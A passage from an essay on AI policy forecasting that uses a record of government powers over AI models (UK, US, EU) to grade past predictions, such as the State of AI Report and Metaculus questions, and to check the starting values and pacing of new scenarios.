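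Vague questions are harder to learn from. Metaculus asked whether institutions at the 2023 UK summit would make "concrete and meaningful commitments" on AI safety, and resolved the question as no. Developers had agreed at the summit to let governments test their models, which some people would call a meaningful commitment.

The annual State of AI Report publishes predictions and grades them itself a year later. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) says it was right in 2023 that global governance would hardly get beyond voluntary commitments. It gave itself a "partial" for predicting that early enforcement of the EU's AI Act would be softer than expected, and another for predicting that Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would strike it down. Trump did issue an order against those laws, but the Court had not ruled on it. Graded separately, the prediction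 about the order would have been nearly right and the one about the Court would have been unresolved. With half credit for partials, the report's seven graded policy predictions score 64 per cent, but few of them concern what a regulator can do.

### Why a scenario can be useful without coming true

A scenario isn't wrong just because its events didn't happen. The Metaculus workshop described four worlds in 2030, and at most one of them can closely resemble the real one, even if all four were sensible. The Government Office for Science said that its first scenarios were "not predictions" and that the real future would probably mix elements of them all. It makes sense to judge *AI 2027* more strictly, because it was an attempt to predict.

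The table also covers only three years and three wealthy governments. The only fall in capacity it records resulted from one American election. A longer record might show that new governments often dismantle such bodies, or that this case was unusual.

Because of secrecy, more public evidence doesn't always mean more capacity. If American officials have been rejecting models in private since 2025, the recorded increase in US powers between August 2025 and December 2026 may partly reflect better reporting. Coders should keep the question marks when they share the table, and revise old values when new documents appear.

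Hindsight can affect the coders too. A coder who knows that the UK lost access in September 2026 may judge the promises of November 2023 to be less credible than they seemed at the time. Giving coders only documents from before each date being coded reduces this problem, though people who follow AI policy will remember what happened next.

### Testing a new scenario against the record

Scenario teams can use the record most directly to reject starting values that were already false. In a scenario that begins in December 2026, the UK can't have a legal right to test unreleased models, and the European Commission must be able to fine OpenAI. Older scenarios need the same check before anyone reuses them. The UK Government Office for Science's first set is dated January 2024 but was published in April 2025, and in between the US revoked its reporting duty. The office replaced the set in 2026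 because AI, its adoption and world politics had all changed. A team can often keep an old scenario's plot and correct the starting values.

Designers can also use the record to check how quickly a government gains powers in a scenario. In the Diplomacy scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, the US centre seems to gain a veto over a model's release between January and September 2027. The EU needed 26 months to gain a similar power, but California put a less demanding law into effect in three months, so nine months is fast but not impossible. The scenario should specify which law created the veto and when Congress passed it.

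In Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025), 18 forecasters collectively gave a 10 per cent chance that the government would have this power over frontier AI before 2028. Since then the government has used export controls to block a release to foreigners, so the answer may depend on what counts as a "formal veto".

Teams can also use the record of what governments built to avoid discarding unusual but realistic scenarios. A team doing morphological analysis might rule out a scenario in which a regulator can withdraw models but never sees them before release, or one in which excellent testers have no legal powers. In December 2026, the EU was in the first situation and the UK was in the second.
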